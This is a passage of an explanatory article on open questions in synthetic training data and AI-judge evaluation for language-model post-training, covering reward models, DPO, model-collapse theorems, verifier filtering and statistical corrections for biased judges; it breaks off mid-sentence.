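# Open questions in synthetic data and evaluation for language-model post-training

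## How language models came to write training data and grade answers

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict how a text continues, using a very large body of writing, mostly from the web. The resulting model continues text well but is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the numbering of the year 2009. Post-training is all the later training that turns such a model into an assistant. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made by post-training a Llama 3.1 model, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

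At first, people supplied most post-training data by writing example answers and marking the better answer in a pair. Language models now do much of this work, and they also grade the finished assistants. Synthetic data is training data that a model at least partly wrote, edited, labelled or filtered. The practice is routine in industry, but the research on it has gaps. The abstract of Lambert's book lists synthetic data and evaluation among its "understudied or emerging research questions".

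### One prompt and two answers

In one of Lambert's example prompts, a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Answer A warmly tells the user that the worry is normal, suggests one quick run-through and choosing one or two main points, and then recommends rest. Answer B bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking it. Both are correct as far as they go, so an answer key could not rank one above the other. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer.

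The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. If answer A is in the training set, training raises the probability of each word in A, given the prompt and the words before it. OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe (2022) used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage, and people wrote most of them. Ai2's Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million, most of them synthetic, with answers from models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. A model can also write the prompts, by producing variations on a few seed examples, so the nervous speaker in our example may be invented. Developers call it distillation when one model, the teacher, writes the training answers that another model, the student, learns from.

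SFT shows the student what to write, but not what would be worse. For that, developers collect preference pairs, each made up of one prompt and two answers, with one answer marked as better. The approach relies on people and models being able to reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write it themselves, a point Lambert stresses.

The model in training, seen as a source of answers, is called the policy. Answers sampled from it are on-policy data, and answers from any other source are off-policy data. A preference pair can contain two on-policy answers, two off-policy answers, or one of each. A person or a model then marks the preferred answer. Preference labels or scores that come from a model are called AI feedback.

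Suppose the labeller picks A. Developers can use this pair, with many thousands of others, to train a reward model, a model that gives any answer a numerical score. The training relies on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives a probability of about 0.82 that a labeller will choose A. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. That penalty is 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if the labeller chose B, so an unexpected label changes the reward model much more than an expected one.

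The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82, so a reward of 2.0 means nothing by itself. The penalty measures how well the reward model fits the labels, whatever the labeller preferred. If a labeller always chose the longer answer, for example, a reward model could fit the labels almost perfectly.

With the reward model in hand, developers turn to reinforcement learning. The policy generates fresh answers to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Written out, the algorithm tries to maximise

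average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. The second term is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. Without some restraint, optimisation tends to turn up answers that score well and aren't good.

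Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and puts a different quantity in place of the score:

r(answer) = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

An answer's implicit reward is thus how much more probable it has become than it was under the starting model. Training lowers the penalty by widening the gap between A's reward and B's. DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less compute, which made post-training much more accessible to small groups. In its basic form, it uses a fixed set of pairs, which often contain other models' answers.

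Some prompts need no preference, because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or a piece of code and issue the reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers have recently used rubrics to extend the idea to tasks that are harder to check. In one scheme, which appears in abbreviated form in Lambert's *Lecture 7*, a model writes between 7 and 20 weighted criteria for each prompt. A model then grades the policy's answers against these criteria, and the grade serves as the reward. For the nervous speaker, one criterion might be that the answer proposes something the user can do tonight.

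Evaluation comes last. A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. When answers can't be scored against an answer key, developers commonly use an AI judge, a language model prompted to score or compare them. (The term also covers a model that does this job in a labelling pipeline.) In a comparison, the judge receives the finished assistant's answer next to a reference answer and names the better one. The assistant's win rate is the share of comparisons in which its answer is judged better. In MT-Bench, an early test of chat ability, the judge was told to give a short explanation followed by a verdict for one side or a tie, and to let neither the order nor the length of the answers influence it. Developers have to test whether a judge can follow that instruction.

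### Where AI feedback began

AI feedback at scale goes back to constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022 and used for its Claude models. Lambert calls it the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for this kind of training. The "constitution" is a list of principles written by people, such as whether an answer is truthful or encourages violence.

The method produces two kinds of data. For the first, the model answers a prompt, receives a principle from the list, and revises its answer to fit. It repeats this with further principles, and the developers fine-tune on the prompt and the last revision. For the second, a feedback model receives a prompt, some of the principles and two answers labelled (A) and (B), and chooses between them. In early versions, the developers ended the text with "The answer is:" and took whichever letter the model gave the higher probability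 as its choice. They then trained a reward model on the chosen and rejected answers in the usual way. Anthropic's paper called the second procedure reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a name that now covers a much wider family of methods.

People still write the principles, a page or so of text that replaces a very large number of individual judgements. The feedback therefore depends heavily on how the feedback model applies a principle to cases its writers did not consider.

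### Why the practice spread

Lambert dates the change to the arrival of GPT-4-class models. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In his account, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-Turbo were too unreliable to generate training data or supervise its production, and the ability to judge answers emerged between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is a practitioner's judgement, and constitutional AI, which came earlier, shows that the threshold was not sharp. His claim is probably best read as describing when the method became dependable enough for general use.

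Synthetic training sets have grown much larger since then. Stanford Alpaca, an early set from 2023, had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The Tülu 3 fine-tuning set of 2024 had about 500 million tokens. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 set of worked reasoning, had 1.2 million prompts and, by Lambert's estimate, about 10 billion tokens. Most of the increase from Tülu 3 to OpenThoughts 3 came from longer answers.

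Cost is a major reason language models came to write training data and grade answers. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs about $1 to $10, sometimes more, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. Human data also takes longer to collect. He describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with much of the early data thrown away while the buyer and vendor work out what they want. With an AI labeller, a team can change the instructions and relabel the whole set. These differences don't establish how useful each kind of label is for training, which requires comparing the two sources at equal budgets.

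Lambert also passes on a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are more consistent and more biased. If ten people compared the two answers to the nervous speaker, seven might choose the warm one, and in another group of ten, six might. This noise averages out with enough labels. An AI labeller might choose the warm answer every time, even for users who would have been better served by the blunt one. Collecting more labels from the same model would repeat the mistake. The labels would also look like good data, because consistent labels are easy for a reward model to fit.

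The rule is a useful starting point but shouldn't be relied on heavily. Lambert calls it colloquial and says he heard it in early debates over the two methods. His book also lists systematic errors by human labellers, who reward flattery and length and give too much weight to an answer's opening. "Little bias" can therefore only mean less bias than the alternative, and how much less will depend on the task.

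Models have replaced people more in some tasks than in others. Lambert thinks synthetic data has largely replaced human-written answers for SFT, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. He considers the evidence on preference labels mixed, because academic studies report comparable results from AI labels while the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, models do much of the scoring, but people still have to create the benchmarks and establish the correct answers.

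### When the writer is also the grader

These roles often fall to the same kind of model, and sometimes to the very same one. Suppose that current models share a taste for warm, neatly organised answers. The teacher writes them, the labeller prefers them, the reward model learns to score them highly, and the judge awards them the win. Every number the developer looks at improves. At no point has anyone found out whether the speaker got better advice. An error that all the models share leaves no disagreement behind for anyone to notice, and Lambert cites research in which models favoured their own answers over those of others. (A separate worry, model collapse, concerns the loss of variety when models train repeatedly on model-written text.)

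Avoiding this circularity requires an outside comparison. The simplest is to have people judge the same pairs and count how often the judge agrees with them. Raw agreement can mislead, because two raters who toss coins will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, then dividing by the maximum possible value of that difference. If two raters agree on 80 pairs in 100 and chance alone would give 50, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6.

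Benchmarks for reward models typically measure how often a model scores the known better answer above the worse one. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". The reward model stands in for people's preferences, and the benchmark measures how well it ranks pairs of answers, but the developer wants a good policy at the end of training.

Benchmarks for finished assistants are also vulnerable to contamination and benchmark-specific tuning. Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test material, exact or reworded, in training data. It can happen by accident, because benchmarks sit on public web pages and users paste test questions into chat services whose logs later become training data. Benchmark-specific tuning means optimising for a benchmark's style or type of task without training on its test items. Either can raise a score without making the assistant more useful. A score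 is valid if it measures the quality it is taken to measure. It can be repeatable without being valid, as when a judge always prefers the longer answer regardless of quality.

Six questions about all this are still open:

1. Can AI feedback replace human feedback in training, and on which kinds of prompt?
2. Which model should write the training answers, a stronger teacher or the student itself?
3. Does a reward model's benchmark score predict how good a policy trained against it will be?
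4. How far can developers trust the verdicts of an AI judge?
5. How much of a benchmark score is leaked test material?
6. Do scores track the quality that people meet when they use the assistant?

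## What proofs show about training on model-written data

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that occurs as models train on earlier models' output. Most discussion of it concerns model-written web pages that end up in pretraining data, but *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the same loop arises when developers repeatedly fine-tune a pretrained model on generated data. The proofs deal with much simpler models, usually a bell curve or a linear regression, so they can show exactly where an error enters and which conditions must hold for it to grow.

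### A bell curve that shrinks

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on text generated by its earlier versions. Rare events in the original data disappeared and the model's behaviour narrowed. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists the three causes that Shumailov and colleagues gave: a finite sample misses part of the original data, the model can't represent the original exactly, and training doesn't find the best available fit. A finite sample alone is enough to cause collapse, as the example of a bell curve shows.

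Take a Gaussian (a bell curve) with variance σ². Draw n samples and fit a new Gaussian by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable. Then throw the samples away, draw n new ones from the fitted curve, and fit again. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average the fitted variance comes out too small, by a factor of (n − 1)/n. The next round starts from the narrower curve, which gives

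expected variance after t rounds = σ² × ((n − 1)/n)^t

With n = 100, each round keeps 99% of the variance on average, and 100 rounds keep 0.99^100, or about 37%.

That average overstates how much variance a typical run keeps, because a few runs with a large variance pull it up. In a typical run, only about 13% is left. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would correct the estimate and hold the average at 100%, but the typical run would still fall to about 36%. The loss therefore comes mainly from repeated resampling, and a better formula for the variance doesn't prevent it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the standard deviation shrinks to zero on a timescale of roughly n rounds, so larger samples delay the collapse.

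They also show that the time a model takes to forget a word is approximately proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text. Suppose one answer in 100 advises our nervous speaker to practise in the actual room. If a model that has learned the frequencies perfectly writes 100 new answers, the chance that none contains the advice is again 0.99^100, about 37%. Advice that appeared in five of the original answers has a 0.6% chance of vanishing in that round. Once advice vanishes in this idealised process, it cannot return.

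### Keeping the old data

The bell curve forgets everything except the latest samples. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that training sets in practice mostly grow, with new machine-written text joining what was already there. They compared the two cases in linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs and the true labels contain random noise of variance σ². Each round supplies n examples. The model fits its weights by least squares, writes new labels for the same inputs with fresh noise, and passes them on. After t rounds, the error on real data is

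replacing old labels: σ²d/(n − d − 1) × t

accumulating all labels: σ²d/(n − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, about 1.645, no matter how many rounds follow. Labels from round i make up only 1/i of the data at that point, so their noise moves the weights by an amount proportional to 1/i, which becomes 1/i² when squared.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider an intermediate case where developers discard the old data but generate a synthetic set i times as large in round i. The sum then becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error.

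| Rounds | Replace | Replace with ever larger sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

With 10 inputs, 111 examples per round and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.1. After ten rounds, it is 1.0 if each round's data replaces the previous data and 0.155 if the data accumulates. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proves that, under further assumptions, larger synthetic sets alone can also keep the error bounded if their size grows faster than linearly with the round number.

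Experiments mostly agree with the linear result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Error rose with replacement and stayed level or fell with accumulation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment tests fidelity to the starting data rather than to human writing. In their image models, error rose slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Barzilai and Shamir that even accumulation avoids collapse only under regularity conditions.

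The linear theorem limits the damage from synthetic labels but does not show that they help. Every later model is slightly worse than the one trained only on real labels. If all 1,110 examples in the ten-round case had been real and independent, the error would have been about 0.009, roughly 17 times lower than with accumulation. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give, and by that standard the accumulating model has collapsed. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for an error that grows without limit, so by their definition the model has not collapsed. Some of the dispute over model collapse comes from such differences in definition. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers use the term, argues that the same results can count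 as collapse for one researcher and not for another.

### When the teacher has a fixed flaw

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, also use linear regression and come to a much gloomier conclusion. They train a model once, on n examples of which a share p is synthetic. The synthetic labels come from the wrong weights, and c² measures how wrong. When there are many more examples than inputs, the error on real data is approximately

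σ²d/n + p²c²

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, which does not contain n. The error therefore levels off at p²c² unless the synthetic share goes to zero.

Their abstract says a share as small as 1% can cause this. With σ² and c² both equal to 1, a 1% share sets an error floor of 0.0001, and ordinary error doesn't fall that low until there are 10,000 examples per input. With a 10% share the floor is 0.01, which ordinary error reaches at 100 examples per input. A small share of flawed data eventually stops further progress, but a developer might never collect enough data to notice. In experiments with GPT-2 models on children's stories, Dohmatob and colleagues found that good synthetic text slowed the gains from more data, and they expected a plateau to follow.

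Lambert calls model collapse "an outdated worry". He considers it mostly a failure of "unfiltered, single-model, self-training loops" and says that developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using diverse teachers, removing duplicates and filtering strictly for quality. His account fits the bell-curve example, but it doesn't address the theorem of Dohmatob and colleagues. They show that training once on data from a single flawed teacher is enough to cause collapse, and that mixing in real data lowers the error floor without removing it.

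The two theorems differ in what they assume about the teacher's errors. Gerstgrasser and colleagues assume random errors that average to zero and shrink when each round has more examples. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a flaw that stays the same size however much data the student is trained on. The first theorem also adds rounds at a fixed number of examples per round, while the second adds examples within one round. Both can be true of the same model. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), a theory of image-style generators, likewise finds that truncation, an error in the method, makes a model drift steadily from the real data even when every round includes a fixed share of fresh real samples.

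Dohmatob and colleagues find a partial solution, which is to mix fresh real data with the previous model's output in each round. The teacher's flaw then shrinks from round to round, and more data helps again. The procedure requires a large supply of real data and reliable labels for which examples are real. In their experiments, it also did worse than training on the real portion alone.

The same algebra applies to Lambert's suggestion of using diverse teachers. If k teachers contribute equally and their flaws are unrelated, the floor drops from p²c² to p²c²/k, but it stays at p²c² if they share a flaw. The benefit depends on how much current models' mistakes differ, which the algebra does not establish.

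The theorem is also difficult to apply to post-training because Dohmatob and colleagues count as synthetic any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data. A tired human writer can produce such data as easily as a model can. Lambert holds that distillation beats most human writers at scale, and if he is right, the human answers may have the larger c. The theorem describes the harm done by data that differs from the test distribution, but only experiments can establish whether human or model answers differ more.

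### Selecting answers with a verifier

Filtering, another of Lambert's remedies, has a theorem of its own. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, study a generator that attaches one of two labels to each example and is wrong with probability p (an error rate here, no longer a share of the data). A verifier keeps a correct label with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. A simple linear classifier then trains on what remains. With unlimited data it becomes perfectly accurate if

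p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

and perfectly wrong if p is above that threshold. Rearranged, the condition is (1 − p)φ > pψ, which simply means that correct labels must outnumber wrong ones after filtering.

Suppose that the generator is wrong 70% of the time, and the verifier keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones. The threshold is 0.75, so training succeeds. Of every 100 labels, 27 correct and 21 wrong ones survive. If the verifier kept half of the wrong labels, 35 of them would survive and training would fail. A verifier can therefore make many mistakes and still be useful, but not if it only repeats the generator's judgement. In the linear version of the theory, the verifier keeps a label when it would have given the same one. A generator that checks its own labels in this way keeps all of them, so φ and ψ are both 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the same as with no filter.

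Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer trained to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a task where a program can check each answer. The model's single best guess was right to within 1% in 20.2% of cases. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was right in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate it rated most probable was right in only 19.2%. A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered examples from this generator did worse than the generator, while selecting the training examples with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy.

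A model that is good at a task is evidently not always good at filtering another model's attempts at it. In their test on news summaries, Llama 3 was a better summariser than Llama 2, but when it selected among Llama 2's summaries, the model trained on its selections did about as well as one trained on a random selection. Training on summaries that Llama 2 selected from its own output worked better.

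The theorem covers a single round. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses repeated rounds in linear regression, where filtering reduces random error but introduces the verifier's bias. Whether a round helps depends on that bias, on how selective the verifier is, and on the number of synthetic samples. *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports experiments with a reward model as the filter. With the same amount of data in every round, performance rose and then fell. When the amount grew from round to round, performance generally rose, although some runs declined after very extensive fine-tuning.

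### Where new information could come from

A filter chooses among answers that already exist. Gan and Liu (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, ask how the answers could contain anything that the developers' few real examples did not. In an ordinary network, information about the input can only shrink on its way through the layers, and theorists speak of an information bottleneck. Gan and Liu call generation a "reverse bottleneck", because the generator adds what it learned in its own pretraining. They define the information gain as

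ΔI = H(output) − I(prompt, output)

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and I is mutual information, here the part of that unpredictability for which the prompt accounts. The rest comes from the generator. If every seed example concerns job interviews and the teacher adds wedding speeches, the speeches are new to the training set, though not to the teacher.

This is a sensible explanation of distillation, but the mathematics gives it limited support. Gan and Liu prove an upper bound on the gap between the trained model's error on the real task and its error on the synthetic data. The bound contains −ΔI, but it also contains the entropy of the generator's contribution. For discrete data such as text, their definitions imply that this entropy is always at least as large as ΔI, so a larger gain doesn't necessarily tighten the bound. A further theorem gives only an upper limit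 on the benefit from synthetic data, which is compatible with no benefit at all. A teacher that produced random words would also have a high ΔI, because entropy doesn't distinguish knowledge from noise.

Gan and Liu checked the theory on mixtures of bell curves. Synthetic data helped more when the generator had components that the task needed but the real examples lacked, and less when the generator had more irrelevant components. Gan and Liu lacked the computing resources to test real language models.

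If the account is roughly right, a student that trains on its own answers cannot draw on another model's pretraining, so the new information must come from somewhere else. In the eigenvalue experiment, it came from the verifier. For the Llama 2 summaries, Feng and colleagues point to the additional news articles, which the generator had not seen during fine-tuning.

### Few rounds, filters and several teachers

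Post-training usually involves few rounds, so the slow shrinkage of the bell curve matters little. Three rounds at n = 100 keep 97% of the variance on average. Rare material is less safe, because what protects a piece of advice is the number of examples that contain it, and a million prompts may include only a handful about stage fright. The proofs also mostly assume that models sample faithfully from what they have learned. Developers often prefer the most probable or highest-scoring answer, which discards variety on purpose. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw error rise faster under replacement when they sampled at a lower temperature, a setting that favours likely words. (Training experiments, which come later, measure the loss of diversity directly.)

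The verifier condition carries over best to mathematics and code, where developers can measure φ and ψ against known answers. The nervous speaker example has no correct label to count. Even when a correct label exists, an average can mislead, because a language model can learn different answers for different topics. For example, a filter that leaves a correct majority overall may leave a wrong majority on medical questions, and the model will learn the wrong answers to those questions. AI judges make systematic errors of this kind, and a separate set of proofs covers these errors.

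Theoretical work on training with several teachers has only begun. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that little work has examined the long-term effects of models deliberately training on one another's data. None of the theorems in this section covers a pipeline in which several teachers write the answers, a related model filters them, and the student later becomes a teacher itself.

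The proofs also don't cover preference training, since they include no preference pairs, learned reward model, or penalty for moving away from a starting model. Most of them measure success as closeness to an original distribution, which poorly suits the purpose of post-training. The base model that followed George W. Bush's name with the governor of Florida was imitating web text quite well, and its developers trained it to stop. A theorem about post-training would need a measure of answer quality that doesn't depend on the original text or the filter, and these proofs don't supply one for open-ended prompts.

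## What proofs show about imperfect judges and reward models

An AI judge that grades a finished assistant can make the same two mistakes as a filter on training data, and the rates of those mistakes determine how far its score is from the truth. The filter's φ corresponds to the judge's true-positive rate (TPR), the share of good answers it passes, and ψ corresponds to its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of bad answers it passes. Both rates depend on what counts as a good answer, which the proofs generally define by human labels.

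### A lead that comes from the judge

If a share p of a model's answers is good, the judge's observed pass rate q is

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Suppose that two models each answer well 60% of the time, but one writes plainly and the other writes polished prose. The judge passes 90% of the good answers from either model. It passes 20% of the plain model's bad answers and 30% of the polished model's, because polish makes a bad answer harder to spot. The pass rates are then 0.62 and 0.66, so the polished model appears to lead by four points when there is no real difference. Solving for p gives the correction:

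p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two models this gives 0.42/0.7 and 0.36/0.6, both 0.6. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges, assuming TPR and FPR differ. If they were equal, the judge would pass good and bad answers equally often, so its verdicts would contain no information.

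Raw scores mislead even when the judge's error rates are the same for every model. The measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR), so with rates of 0.9 and 0.2 a ten-point lead shows up as seven points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the error depends on the model's quality. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 overrates models that are right less than 75% of the time and underrates better ones.

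To use the correction, developers need to estimate the two rates from answers that both people and the judge have labelled. For the plain model, if people have checked 100 good and 100 bad answers, the formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.60 ± 0.07, even with unlimited verdicts from the AI judge. That interval is too wide to distinguish models a few points apart.

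Lee and colleagues show that a judge's true-positive and false-positive rates can be estimated once and reused on a test set with a different mix of good and bad answers, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is good. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on such an assumption. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs as similar or not similar, and the correction used a true-positive rate of 0.871 and a false-positive rate of 0.032, both estimated from 164 pairs.

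The polished model breaks the assumption. If a developer applies the plain model's rates to both, the corrected scores are 0.60 and 0.657, and the false lead grows from four points to nearly six. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a much worse case on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro. By the benchmark's answer key, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared rates put it 33 points behind. The judge's TPR − FPR was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Estimating separate rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval for the difference then ran from −64 to +53 points.

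Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model as a warning sign, but a shared correction can mislead even when these values are similar. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied, and chance could explain the difference between their TPR − FPR values. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

### Correcting many AI verdicts with a few human labels

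Prediction-powered inference (PPI) doesn't need the two error rates. People label a small random sample of a model's answers, and the judge grades both that sample and a much larger one. The estimate is

judge's pass rate on the large sample + average of (human label − judge label) on the small sample

Suppose the judge passes 66% of 10,000 answers. On another 200 answers, the judge passes 67% and people pass 61%. The judge's pass rate is six points too high on those 200, so we subtract six points from 66% and estimate 60%. The human labels alone would have given 61%, with more random error. If the 200 answers were unusually good by chance, both pass rates would rise, and most of that error would cancel in the difference. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its verdicts correlate poorly with the human labels.

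PPI makes no assumption about why the judge errs, but it needs fresh human labels for every model. Fiedler shows that reusing one model's labels for another turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen correction, which assumes constant error rates. On the biology questions, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true figure.

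### Why a weaker judge saves at most half the labels

Uncorrected scores from a judge weaker than the models it grades can reverse the models' ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and its answers serve as the key. A model that gets the same 80 right and 5 more disagrees with the judge only on those 5, so it scores 95. A better model that gets the same 80 right and 15 more scores 85. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that this reversal always happens when every model is right wherever the judge is right.

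They then ask how many human labels a correction can save. If ρ is the correlation between the human and AI verdicts, and AI verdicts are unlimited, n human labels become worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels. For pass-or-fail verdicts and random samples, they prove that no unbiased method can do better, and PPI with the best weighting achieves it.

When the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, and the model is right 60% of the time, ρ² is about 0.5, so 200 human labels are worth about 400. For a model that is right 90% of the time, they are worth only about 290, even though the judge's agreement with people rises from 86% to 89%. A judge that passed every answer from the better model would agree with people 90% of the time but save no human labels.

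The main theorem shows that if a judge's rate of agreement with people is between 50% and the model's accuracy, ρ² is at most one half. Such a judge can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge with 90% agreement makes 10 mistakes in grading the 100 answers. If the judge catches all 10 of the model's failures, its mistakes must all be correct answers that it rejected, so half of its 20 rejections are wrong. With this judge, human labels would be worth 1.8 times their number.

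This condition matters for frontier models because a newly released model may well be better than every available judge. The comparison assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. If judging is easier, the limit is higher, and a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each human label as informative as up to four labels used without a judge. The theorem also assumes that the human labels are correct and that developers choose at random which answers people label. Dorner and colleagues tested a stratified version of PPI, which samples separately from different groups of answers, but for frontier models it rarely improved on stratified sampling without a judge by more than a factor of two.

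The condition often fails for win rates. When two assistants are closely matched, each wins about half the time, and any judge better than a coin toss agrees with people more often than that. The theorem's limit of two then doesn't apply, but in practice the gain may still be about that size. If the true win rate is 50% and errors are equally likely in both directions, a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time makes a set of human labels worth 1.96 times as many. Dorner and colleagues cite 85% agreement for MT-Bench, and in their tests on that benchmark the factor came close to two for some models but didn't reach it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it was often much lower. It exceeded two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B or, slightly, when the judge reported probabilities instead of verdicts.

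### Newer corrections and what they assume

The theorem doesn't cover corrections that tolerate a little bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, and uses human labels to bound the error rates, which prevents implausible estimates when labels are scarce. For example, if the judge caught 27 of 30 failures that people had confirmed, the method would restrict the share of failures the judge catches to between about 0.81 and 0.94.

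The basic method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% against the strongest alternative. If error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, those gains match the effect of roughly 10% and 40% more human labels. The method assumes that the human-labelled and AI-labelled answers are independent samples from the same model. Its bounds are 75% intervals, so each will miss the true rate about a quarter of the time, and a miss introduces bias.

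Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, move the correction from evaluation into training. Suppose that an AI labeller always prefers the warm answer to our nervous speaker, while seven people in ten do. Mixing 9,000 AI labels with 1,000 human labels yields a training set in which the warm answer wins 97% of the time. A correction would instead measure the 30-point difference on the human-labelled pairs and subtract it from the AI figure, which gives 70%. Their debiased version of DPO does this with the training penalty:

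penalty on AI-labelled pairs − average of (penalty with the AI label − penalty with the human label) on human-labelled pairs

When the human-labelled answers come from a different model than the AI-labelled ones, as they often do, Xia and colleagues weight each human-labelled pair by how much more probable its answers are under the model that wrote the AI-labelled set. These weights multiply probabilities across whole answers, so a few pairs could dominate the correction. The method also assumes the Bradley-Terry formula. Their second method avoids this assumption by estimating preference probabilities directly. In experiments on sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue, both methods came close to matching a policy trained entirely on human labels. Developers cannot use either method to learn what people prefer on kinds of prompt that the human-labelled set leaves out.

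### An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

So far, the trouble has been verdicts that are wrong. A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still be a poor teacher, because reinforcement learning uses the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. Suppose that the policy writes each of four answers to the nervous speaker a quarter of the time, and that two reward models score them as follows. (All the numbers are invented.)

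| Answer | True quality | Narrow scores | Wide scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, with a plan | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| Blunt, with a plan | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| Warm, no plan | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| Blunt, no plan | 0.1 | 0.49 | 0.1 |

The narrow scores rank all six pairs correctly. The wide scores rank one pair incorrectly, so the reward model that produced them would do worse on an accuracy benchmark. Basic reinforcement learning makes an answer more probable in proportion to how far its score is above the average. The narrow scores are at most 0.015 from their average, so they barely change the policy. If each answer has its own adjustable weight, true quality initially rises about 24 times faster with the wide scores.

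Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over answers sampled from the policy. The time that training needs to achieve a given improvement is at least proportional to

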